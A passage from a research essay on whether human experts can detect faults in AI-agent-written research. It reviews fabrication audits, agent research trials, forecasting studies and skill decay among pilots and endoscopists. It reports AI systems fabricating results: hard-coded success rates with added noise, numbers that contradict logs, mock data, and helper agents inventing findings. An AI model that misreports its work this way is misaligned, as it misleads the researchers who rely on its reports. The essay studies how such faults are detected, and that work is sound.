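*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a program that looks for mismatches between a table's wording and its numbers. It identified a high share of the papers with tables that a language model had made up, with few false alarms and no access to code. But made-up tables are easier to detect than some other faults, because a language model wrote the numbers directly. When an agent runs a real experiment on the wrong data, the numbers come from a computation and may not look unusual.

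### Papers that their own code contradicts

Luo and colleagues knew which projects were faulty, partly because they had introduced faults themselves. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues looked for naturally occurring faults in 144 AI-generated papers that came with code. Ninety came from three automated systems (AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS), and 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

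FabScore uses a coding agent to audit a paper. The agent lists every numerical result and figure, then reads the code and any stored output for contradictions. If reading isn't enough to check a claim, the agent runs the code. A claim counts as a fabrication when the paper doesn't match the code, so the term includes honest programming errors as well as invented results.

| Verdict | Share of 6,978 claims | Most common reason |
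|---|---|---|
| Code or output supports the claim | 50.0% | – |
| Not enough code to tell | 28.8% | – |
| Experiment fabrication: the code does not do what the paper describes | 16.8% | Simulated or fixed values replace part of the experiment (45% of cases) |
| Result fabrication: the number differs from the program's output | 3.0% | The number conflicts with stored logs (86%) |
| Data fabrication: the code uses different data | 1.4% | Mock data replace real data (65%) |

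Few of these fabrications would be obvious from reading the report. Impossible values were the main reason for only 2.9% of the result fabrications, or about six of the 1,479 fabrications of all types. About 21 more involved datasets that don't exist or are misnamed, which someone in the field might notice.

One conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5%, defined as the share of attempts in which the program reached its goal. But the evaluation code contained a fixed rate of 0.85 and a command that added random noise. The average and spread are both believable, so the tests for excessive tidiness would not flag the result. A paper from FARS reported a gain of about 10 points, but the system's own results file gives 2.2. Both gains are plausible, so a reader would need the file to know which one the experiment produced.

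Six people with experience in AI research checked the auditor's work on 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each reported fabrication separately and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%, and agreed with the auditor about the type in 119 of those. They could see the auditor's explanations and examined only the claims it had flagged, so their check doesn't measure how many fabrications the auditor missed or how many the six would have noticed from the paper alone.

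The first agent probably missed many fabrications. Chen and colleagues also tried a different coding agent on the same 30 papers. Its precision was lower, at 80%, but they confirmed 270 of its findings. If the two agents listed roughly the same claims, the first missed at least 128 fabrications, and the overall rate of 21.2% is too low.

The rate also varies greatly between systems. It was 53.6% of claims for MLR-Agent and 0.4% for FARS, the newest of the three. Only three of 30 FARS papers contained any fabrication. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS benefits from better models and a more elaborate design. Readers whose expectations come from the systems of 2024 and 2025 may therefore be too suspicious of newer ones.

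AI reviewers had also read the conference papers. In 38 papers, FabScore found 1,027 fabrications, and the reviews had raised concerns about 142 of these (13.8%). The share was highest for data fabrications (52%) and lowest for experiment fabrications (10%). When a review did raise concerns about a fabricated claim, the reviewer had usually noticed that the paper contradicted itself. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) states that a reviewer with only the text could not tell if an agent had invented all its ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters).

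### Two reports graded by people who knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for the model and more for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's report as if reviewing it for the conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. One report got a 2 and the other a 1, and both scores mean rejection.

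Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the report with the lower score. He had asked for an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Nguyen wrote that those signals don't work in his experience either, but he rejected the conclusion because a few failures don't prove that every other signal would fail.

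He found other problems in the text. The main text and an appendix described different statistical tests for the same alarm. The agent had written its own version of a competing method although the original code was public. Its proposed alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. He also recognised the alarm as a method that others had already published.

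David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the other report, on whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. Africa pointed out that this could make the control look better than it was. He also thought the agent had failed to produce harmful behaviour largely because its training sets were small and home-made. Such behaviour is finicky to produce even in normal conditions, but a reader who had never tried might have taken the failure as a finding.

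Most of these objections are about which experiments the agent ran and what it concluded from them. An expert can see such faults because the report describes both openly. Africa also suspected that the agent had made some choices after seeing the results, but could not tell from the text whether it had.

The logs showed that the agent working on Africa's question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, having tried only the first of three methods. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Five times, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the main agent caught it before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusions more attractive. The two reports therefore can't show whether experts would have noticed an important hidden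 fault, because apparently there wasn't one.

Before the runs, the team asked twelve of its members and collaborators what they expected. They knew the set-up but not the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a report would earn at least a weak accept, and ten expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Those expectations were fairly accurate. Eleven of them also made guesses about specific events, which were less accurate.

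| Expected event | Respondents who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A loop of errors the agent cannot resolve | 9 of 11 | The agents solved nearly all technical problems themselves |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | The logs showed none |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Both reports exceeded the page limit |
| Invented results | 6 of 11 | Five cases, none of which reached the final draft |

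Readers with these expectations would have looked for selective reporting in two reports that seem to have had none. The sample is tiny, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the reports. The graders also had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A repeat of Nguyen's question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same problems.

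### Reports with known faults

A direct test would give machine learning researchers a set of AI-written reports, some with known faults, and count how many faults they catch and how many sound reports they wrongly flag. Nobody appears to have published such a test. *FARS* (2026) comes fairly close. Its developers had human experts review the system's papers and also audited each paper against its source files. Comparing the reviews with the audits could show which real faults the reviewers missed.

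Researchers have already tested how well AI systems find faults in papers. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that language models asked to detect fabricated papers did only slightly better than chance, and that AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but recommended it anyway. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30; together they caught 93. He did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging passages indiscriminately.

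For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Unreported runs are also missing information, and a reader can catch them only by asking how many runs there were. A report that shows only the best of ten runs gives the reader no particular reason to ask.

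## How accurate are experts' expectations when they are tested?

A researcher can use her expectations before an experiment to predict which of two ideas will work better, and afterwards to notice that a reported number is probably wrong. Most tests of experts measure the first ability, and a bad score on them is weak evidence about the second.

Suppose the true gains from one kind of change scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A researcher who can't tell which of these changes are good will pick the better of two half the time. But if she knows the spread, she can tell that a reported gain of 10 points is implausible, because it is 20 standard deviations from the mean. Similarly, hardly anyone can tell from two strangers' voices which of them is heavier, but everyone knows that a recorded weight of 900 kilograms is a mistake.

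### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of the first ability. (This is a different Wen from the one who compared optimizers.) The team collected pairs of ideas, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. Each pair came from a conference paper that had compared the two ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of them. The team asked 25 researchers in language processing to predict the winners of 45 pairs without showing them the results. Five researchers judged each pair, taking nine minutes per answer on average. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on the topic they judged.

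The five experts' majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin. The experts often chose the more mathematical idea when it was the worse one. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 older pairs and that could look up related papers got 29 right (64.4%).

Wen and colleagues also report 60% for the best expert on each topic. This doesn't show skill, because they chose the best experts by their scores on the same pairs. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average 69%. The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than random guessers would. On average, an expert sided with the panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people guessing at random.

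The test is small, though, so a score of 22 out of 45 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 63%. The model's lead of 15.6 points is also uncertain. If the model's accuracy on each pair were independent of the experts', either the model or the experts, but not both, would be right on about 23 pairs. By the formula for paired comparisons, the standard error of the difference would be √23/45, or 10.7 points, so the lead would be only 1.5 standard errors. The model's score of 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts never saw, is better evidence that it had some skill. The model was also scored more strictly than the experts, because its answer counted only if it stayed the same when the two ideas swapped places.

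The pairs also came from published papers, which seldom include ideas that failed completely. Experts may be better at rejecting such ideas than at ranking two that both worked well enough to appear in a results table.

### What language models have learned to forecast

Even a small model can learn to make such predictions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. After training on most of them, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner in 77.1% of the 869 test pairs. GPT-5, without such training, picked it in 61.1%. Here too an answer had to be right in both orders, so random answers would score about 25%.

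No human experts took this test, and Mule and colleagues left out the closest pairs, keeping only those whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard. On a second set from other fields, which included close pairs, the same model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5, so what it had learned from language benchmarks gave it no advantage there.

Newer models can also estimate how large an effect will be. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight past machine learning competitions. Five models then predicted the new score from the code and a description of each change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best over the 269 changes. It was right 82% of the time about whether the score would get better or worse, and its predictions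 shared about half their variance with the outcomes (R² = 0.49).

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But a good forecaster should also underestimate large changes, because she can't know in advance which changes will have unusually large effects. A fairer test is to take the predictions and see how the outcomes compare. For each extra standard deviation that Opus 5.5 predicted, the score changed by about 0.8 on average (0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope of its predictions against the outcomes), so its predictions were slightly too extreme.

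### Forecasts in other sciences

In the economics study *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), academics and laypeople forecast how 15 kinds of payment or psychological encouragement would affect people's effort at a task. The academics' forecasts were closer to the results, but the academics ranked the 15 no better than the laypeople did. This is what we would expect if expertise teaches people more about what results usually look like than about which idea will work best. Accuracy did not correlate with number of citations, academic rank or experience with similar experiments. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts.

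Experts sometimes rank ideas more accurately than the AI researchers did. For *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected forecasts from 863 academics about seven large experiments on policies such as psychotherapy and encouraging vaccination. About 65% of individual experts correctly identified the better of two policies. The two studies used different kinds of pairs, so the gap between 65% and the AI researchers' 49% may only mean that the paired policies differed more than the paired AI ideas did.

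Replication markets come closer to testing the second ability, because people judge findings that are already published. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a new team repeats an experiment and gets the same result, so the price reflects how likely they think a successful replication is. They have good reason to doubt published findings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that large projects replicated only 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four market projects covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The markets favoured the correct outcome 73% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but it measures the accuracy of groups, not individuals, and a finding can fail to replicate even when the original report contains no error.

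BrainBench tests whether people and language models can tell a published neuroscience abstract from a copy with the same background and methods but different results. In a 2025 study, neuroscientists picked the original about 63% of the time and language models about 81%. The altered results were meant to be plausible, such as a decrease in activity instead of an increase. The neuroscientists' modest score therefore doesn't show that they would miss a result ten times too large.

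### Spotting a number that is wrong

As with AI-written reports, there seems to be no direct test of how well machine learning researchers spot faulty results in general. The closest is a small quiz in *TAB-AUDIT*, the study of made-up tables. Three doctoral students in computer science looked at 50 results tables, half from real papers and half invented by a language model. Their judgements had an AUC of 0.66, meaning a random invented table looked more suspicious to them than a random real one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

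With only 50 tables, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.81, even if three students were enough to represent all researchers. The students also saw each table on its own, without the description of the experiment that would have told them what to expect. The study's program reached 0.99 on papers by the same language model and 0.88 on papers by a newer one, but it judged all the tables in a paper together.

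Other fields have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that reviewers in such trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and that training helped little. In one trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, each manuscript contained nine major errors and reviewers found about three. Many of the planted errors were flaws in the method or the conclusions. Catching them takes careful reading more than a sense of what the numbers should be, so the trials don't isolate that sense either.

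According to *FARS*, 55 volunteers with reviewing experience wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers written by the FARS AI system, and they had access to the code and logs. They reported integrity problems, such as results they could not verify or invented references, in 16.7% of the reviews. The share was 43.5% among reviews with the lowest rating and 2.0% among those with the highest. Low-rated papers may contain more faults, or reviewers may check the logs more carefully once they dislike a paper. The same people rated and checked the papers, so there is no independent count of the faults they missed.

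AI reviewers can be familiar with a field's papers and still miss most of the errors in them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 180 errors in machine learning papers and 177 in astrophysics papers. Two open models specially trained to review machine learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in their own field. The strongest general systems found well over half of even the subtle errors. No people took part, so it is unclear how an experienced researcher would compare.

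### When intuition deserves trust

Without a direct test, the best guide is research on when professionals' intuition works. Gary Klein had spent his career studying firefighters and other experts with impressive intuition, and Daniel Kahneman had spent his documenting errors of judgement. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but mostly didn't. They conclude that skilled intuition develops when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and people have long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander who senses that a building will collapse meets both conditions, but someone who predicts the price of a single share lacks reliable cues, because any public one would already have moved the price.

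Confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions are met, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when they have no skill at the task. The same person may also be skilled at one task but not at a similar one. Auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

Model training seems to be a case of it. The entries below are rough judgements based on how the work is done, since nobody has measured them:

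| Judgement | How regular the results are | How good the feedback is |
|---|---|---|
| Is this loss curve healthy? | Very regular | Good: minutes to days, and the logs often show the cause |
| Will this change improve my model? | Partly regular, but gains are often smaller than the noise | Fair: days, but a single seed can mislead |
| Will the gain survive in a much larger model? | Partly regular | Poor: weeks, and few people get many attempts |
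| Which of two published ideas is better? | Weakly regular | Poor: few readers run both |
| Is a number in someone else's report wrong? | Regular for gross errors, but not for faults with ordinary results | Poor: months or never |

The fourth row fits the results of Wen and colleagues. Kahneman and Klein expect statistical methods to beat people when cues are weak, because these methods detect faint patterns and apply them consistently. They cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology, in which such methods did better than professionals in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in eight.

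A researcher can still be good at part of the task in the last row, because she can reuse what she learned from her own runs. If she has seen hundreds of losses for a certain kind of model, an impossible one will look as odd to her in a stranger's paper as in her own results. She gets much less practice at judging the stranger's honesty or tuning. Repeating a published experiment would give her some feedback, but the work is slow and the feedback is often unclear. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers from the text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. When such an attempt fails, the paper may be wrong, or it may only have left out a setting.

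People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined each patient's tongue by touch without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Researchers can mislead themselves in a similar way, though they don't cause the faults they suspect. Someone who examines the logs only when a result surprises her will find that many surprising results are faulty. She will hardly ever find faults in ordinary results because she doesn't check them, and she may conclude that they are safe.

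### Grokking

Researchers can also wrongly assume that a pattern they have always seen will always hold. If training accuracy is perfect and validation accuracy has been flat for a long time, most would conclude that the model has memorised its data, and would stop the run. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) described models that learned the task long after this point, which they called grokking.

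One of their tasks was division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps around like a clock. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems, and a small transformer trained on half of them. Within 1,000 steps it answered nearly all the training problems correctly, but it did very badly on the others. Its accuracy on those approached 100% only after nearly a million steps.

The experiment was small enough for other groups to repeat with their own code, and many of them saw the same delayed jump. This is evidence against one reasonable suspicion, that a restart had reshuffled the data and leaked validation problems into the training set. Leakage could also be subtler for addition, because a model that saw 3 + 5 in training could solve 5 + 3 in validation just by learning that order doesn't matter. That could not explain the result for division, where order does matter.

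The most convincing evidence came from inside a model. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. It had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies *w*, and to combine the angles with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A model that had only memorised leaked answers would not need this method. The team also found that the method developed gradually while validation accuracy was still flat. Accuracy jumped later, as the model lost what it had memorised.

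### Double descent

Double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows, contradicted an even older expectation. Textbooks taught that the error falls and then keeps rising, because a large model has enough freedom to fit the noise in its training data. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019) showed that the second fall can occur once the model is more than large enough to fit every training example exactly. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues soon found the same pattern in modern networks for images and translation. They sometimes saw it during a single long training run, and they found that adding training data could make a model worse when its size was near the peak in error.

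A sceptic who saw one of these plots might have blamed the peak on a bad learning rate or an unlucky seed, and the second fall on tuning with the test data. More than one kind of evidence answers this. The pattern appeared in many types of model, and mathematicians could derive it exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With *n* training examples, *p* random, independent inputs that follow a bell curve, and noise of variance 1 in the data, the part of the error caused by noise is on average:

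p / (n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1

n / (p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1

The second formula assumes that the program picks the smallest weights that fit the data. For 100 examples, the formulas give:

| Number of inputs | Error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When a model has about as many inputs as examples, almost the only way to fit every example is to use huge weights, which magnify the noise. With 1,000 inputs, countless sets of weights fit every example, and the set with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across the inputs. More inputs are not always better, though, because the total error also includes error from any real pattern the model misses.

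The old expectations had been reliable for the models and training times people normally used. But people usually stopped a run when validation results got worse, so they missed later results that contradicted those expectations. If they stopped every run at step 5,000, for example, watching more runs would not show them what happens at step 500,000.

### The price of a false alarm

A false alarm does little harm if the reader responds by checking. Suppose a check takes four hours, and building on a faulty result would waste 200. If the check reliably finds faults, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a fault is above 4/200, or 2%. Rejecting the result without a check is far riskier. If a sound result would save 1,000 hours of later work, rejection makes sense only when the chance of a fault is above 1,000/(1,000 + 200), or 83%. In the earlier example, a gain above 10 points had a two-in-three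 chance of being faulty, which easily justifies a check but not rejection.

Checking takes many hours when there are many reports. If a reader wrongly suspects 5% of 1,000 sound reports, she will spend 200 hours checking those 50 and find nothing. Her expectations can also lead her to look for the wrong faults. Some colleagues of Kirgis and Kapoor, for example, predicted selective reporting that did not appear in the logs.

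Some checks take too much compute to run. Power's team could train for a million steps because their model was tiny. Most models that memorise their data will not suddenly start to generalise, and nobody would train a large language model a thousand times longer in case it did. Stopping is usually the right decision for large models, but a researcher who stops will rarely find out when she was wrong.

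## Do experienced researchers keep this judgement after they stop running experiments?

A researcher who trained models every week for ten years and now reads reports from agents that do it for her could lose her judgement in three ways. Without practice, she could forget how much results usually vary across five seeds, or lose the ability to spot a bad loss curve at a glance. Even if she forgot nothing, her expectations could become outdated as models, methods and agents improve. Or she could learn the wrong lessons from the agents' reports because they leave out failed runs.

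Forgetting and outdated expectations need different remedies. If she went back to the models she used to train, she would remember what she had forgotten, but her expectations would still be outdated. Nobody appears to have followed machine learning researchers after they stopped running experiments, so the evidence comes from other occupations and from researchers' own accounts.

### Forgetting through disuse

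*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combines 178 results from studies in which adults learned a task, stopped practising it and later took a test. It expresses each result as the drop in the average score since the end of training, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Time without practice | Results | People | Average loss, in standard deviations |
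|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 45 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 3,325 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 680 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 766 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 2,656 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 302 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 670 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 275 | 1.27 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.27 means the average person did worse after the break than about 90% of people had done right after training. The losses don't grow steadily down the table, partly because each row covers different tasks and people. The last row is based on only three results.

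People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 and 0.75, which seems a bad sign for someone whose skill lies in judging numbers. Spotting a wrong figure in a table is closer to recognition than to recall, and losses were slightly smaller on recognition tests (0.85, against 0.96 for recall), but the difference is too small to be very reassuring.

A researcher with ten years of practice is very different from the people in these studies, though. About 88% of the results came from laboratories, where people typically trained until they reached a set standard and then stopped. Earlier reviewers had thought that practice beyond that point was the best protection against forgetting, but Arthur and colleagues could hardly test this, because 83% of the results came with no information about extra practice. On the other hand, they found that people who took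 the later test in a changed setting lost 2.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the same setting. The larger figure comes from only four results and 98 people, but a researcher who learned from watching live training curves and now reads finished reports has certainly changed setting.

Later reviews have more data but don't settle the question. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports and estimates that people lose half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months without use, and half their gain in speed after 13. It covers only skills with a physical component. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* finds modest losses on complex tasks, and larger losses where a task demands more thinking. Arthur and colleagues had found larger losses on open-ended tasks such as problem solving than on fixed sequences such as a pilot's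 preflight checks, but this review finds the reverse. Judging a result is more like solving a problem than following a checklist, so these conflicting findings lead to different forecasts of how quickly that judgement fades.

### Pilots who watch the autopilot

Like researchers who supervise agents, airline pilots who supervise an autopilot are still at work every day. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a device that computes how to steer, turned off.

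The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. With neither aid, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds on the way to the airport, compared with 8% on autopilot, but that difference could be due to chance. They drifted off course in only one of 48 opportunities.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The team took away the computer that normally keeps track of the route and had them navigate with older radio equipment, which none had been practising with. Nearly all could still operate it, but seven of the 16 misjudged, by two nautical miles or more, the point where a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway isn't in sight, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

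The team then disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults without telling the pilots.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags behind | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Compass heading is off | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed that a reading was odd, but many didn't take the obvious next step. All five who ignored the other altimeters strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who looked at them. Pilots who at least sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in training sessions did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

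Of the comparisons with other occupations, these faults are the closest to reading research results. In both cases, one number conflicts with what an experienced person expects, and another source, such as a second altimeter or a run log, could settle the question. If researchers are like the pilots, they will still feel that a number is odd and get worse at following it up. But a pilot has to respond within minutes while flying the aircraft, whereas a reader can take a day. Casner and colleagues also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who flew without automation, so some of the pilots may never have been good at following up an odd reading.

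About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and the study can't show which caused which. If inattention caused the errors, a supervisor who follows each step of an AI agent's work would keep more of her skill than one who waits for the result.

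### Endoscopists on days without AI

The study that people cite most readily on this subject comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking suspicious growths on the screen. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. The centres used the system on some days and not on others, so the team could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

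The doctors, who had 27.6 years of experience on average, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In comments on the Science Media Centre Spain website, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or the mix of patients could have played a part. Its search found no other study of medical AI with direct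 evidence of lost skill. The original team describes its work as generating hypotheses.

Even if AI caused the drop, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Three months is a short time to lose skills built over decades, and the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the system. A change of habit is more plausible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in a letter with the same title as the study. Doctors who rely on the system to spot growths may scan each frame less closely and spend more effort on other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the system is off or wrong.

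A newer trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The odds of finding such a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes the ratio of 0.69 from Poland, although the two teams used different measures.

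Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any bad habit they had picked up from it may have disappeared. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura's team in which unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring, but doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

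Endoscopists and researchers reading results both look for a few abnormal things among many normal ones. But endoscopists have to watch a moving picture continuously, and a laboratory can identify whatever they remove, whereas a researcher who accepts a faulty report may never find out. The Polish result suggests a risk that can arise without years of disuse. A researcher could start reading less closely within weeks of getting an assistant that usually points out the problems.

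### Expectations that go out of date

In the table of 10,000 reports near the beginning, a report of a gain above 10 points had a 68% chance of being faulty, partly because only 1% of sound reports showed gains that large. Suppose methods improve until 10% of them do, and nothing else changes. The chance of a fault becomes:

(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.115 = 17%

A researcher who learned to judge results under the old conditions still thinks the report is probably wrong, even though it is probably right. She has forgotten nothing and reasons as well as she did before.

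How much harm this does depends on how she responds. The 200 faulty reports still show large gains, but the number of sound reports that do has risen from 95 to 950. If she spends four hours checking each report with a large gain, finding one fault takes 23 hours on average instead of 6. Checking is still worthwhile if each fault she finds prevents 200 hours of wasted work. If she rejects large gains without checking, she now rejects ten times as many sound results as before.

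Checking also shows her that suspicious reports are faulty less often than they used to be. If she checked 20 of them, she would expect about 14 to be faulty but find only three or four. A researcher who rejects them unread doesn't learn this and can stay out of date for years.

The fault rate can also rise or fall. If it rose from 5% to 20%, half of the reports with large gains would be faulty, and if it fell to 1%, only 4% would be. Chen and colleagues found even larger differences between automated systems.

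Anthropic has published a result that someone with older expectations would have rejected. In one of its tests, a Claude model has to make a piece of training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, doubling roughly every 2.7 months. Someone who remembered the first figure and allowed for generous progress might have expected 6-fold or 10-fold. She would reasonably have blamed the 52-fold figure on a broken timer, because Sakana's claims of up to 100-fold had turned out to rest partly on a flaw in the evaluation.

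To distinguish the two cases, it helps to ask how wasteful the original code was and whether the faster code still trains an equally good model. The size of the speed-up can't distinguish them. The 52-fold figure is also a company's own result on its own test, so it is reasonable to want those answers, but not to dismiss the figure outright. The same applies to the claim by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that their agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

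Some expectations become outdated much faster than others. The estimates in the last column are rough judgements, except for the two based on published figures.

| Expectation | What would make it wrong | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained model that chooses among 50,257 tokens starts near a loss of 10.82 | Nothing, as long as it gives all tokens equal probability | Indefinitely |
| A correct program can't move data faster than the chip allows | A faster chip | Until the hardware changes |
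| Most changes to the transformer bring little or nothing | A series of unusually good ideas | Retests in 2021 and 2026 both supported it |
| Two runs of the same model differ by about 0.005 in loss | Other data, a larger model or a longer run | Until the next project |
| An agent can make this training code about three times as fast | A better agent | Less than a year |

A retired expert could therefore still be excellent at judging whether a loss is possible but misjudge what an agent could have achieved in the past few days. Old expectations can also be useful. Charles Elkan's first doubt about the MIT materials study depended on remembering what older AI could do, and a reader who knew only current models would not have noticed anything odd.

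### Learning from reports of what worked

A supervisor who sees only finished reports may form new expectations that were never accurate, unlike outdated ones, which at least came from real experience. Suppose agents test 1,000 small changes to a model and write a report whenever the measured gain exceeds 1 point. As in the earlier example, the true gains scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point.

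About 186 changes pass that threshold. Their average measured gain is 1.6 points, but their average true gain is 0.3. Someone who watched all 1,000 runs would learn that a typical change does nothing. The supervisor reads only the 186 reports and concludes that a typical change adds about a point and a half, even though every report is accurate. Reading more reports like these makes her more confident in that conclusion. She can correct it only by seeing some of the other 814 results.

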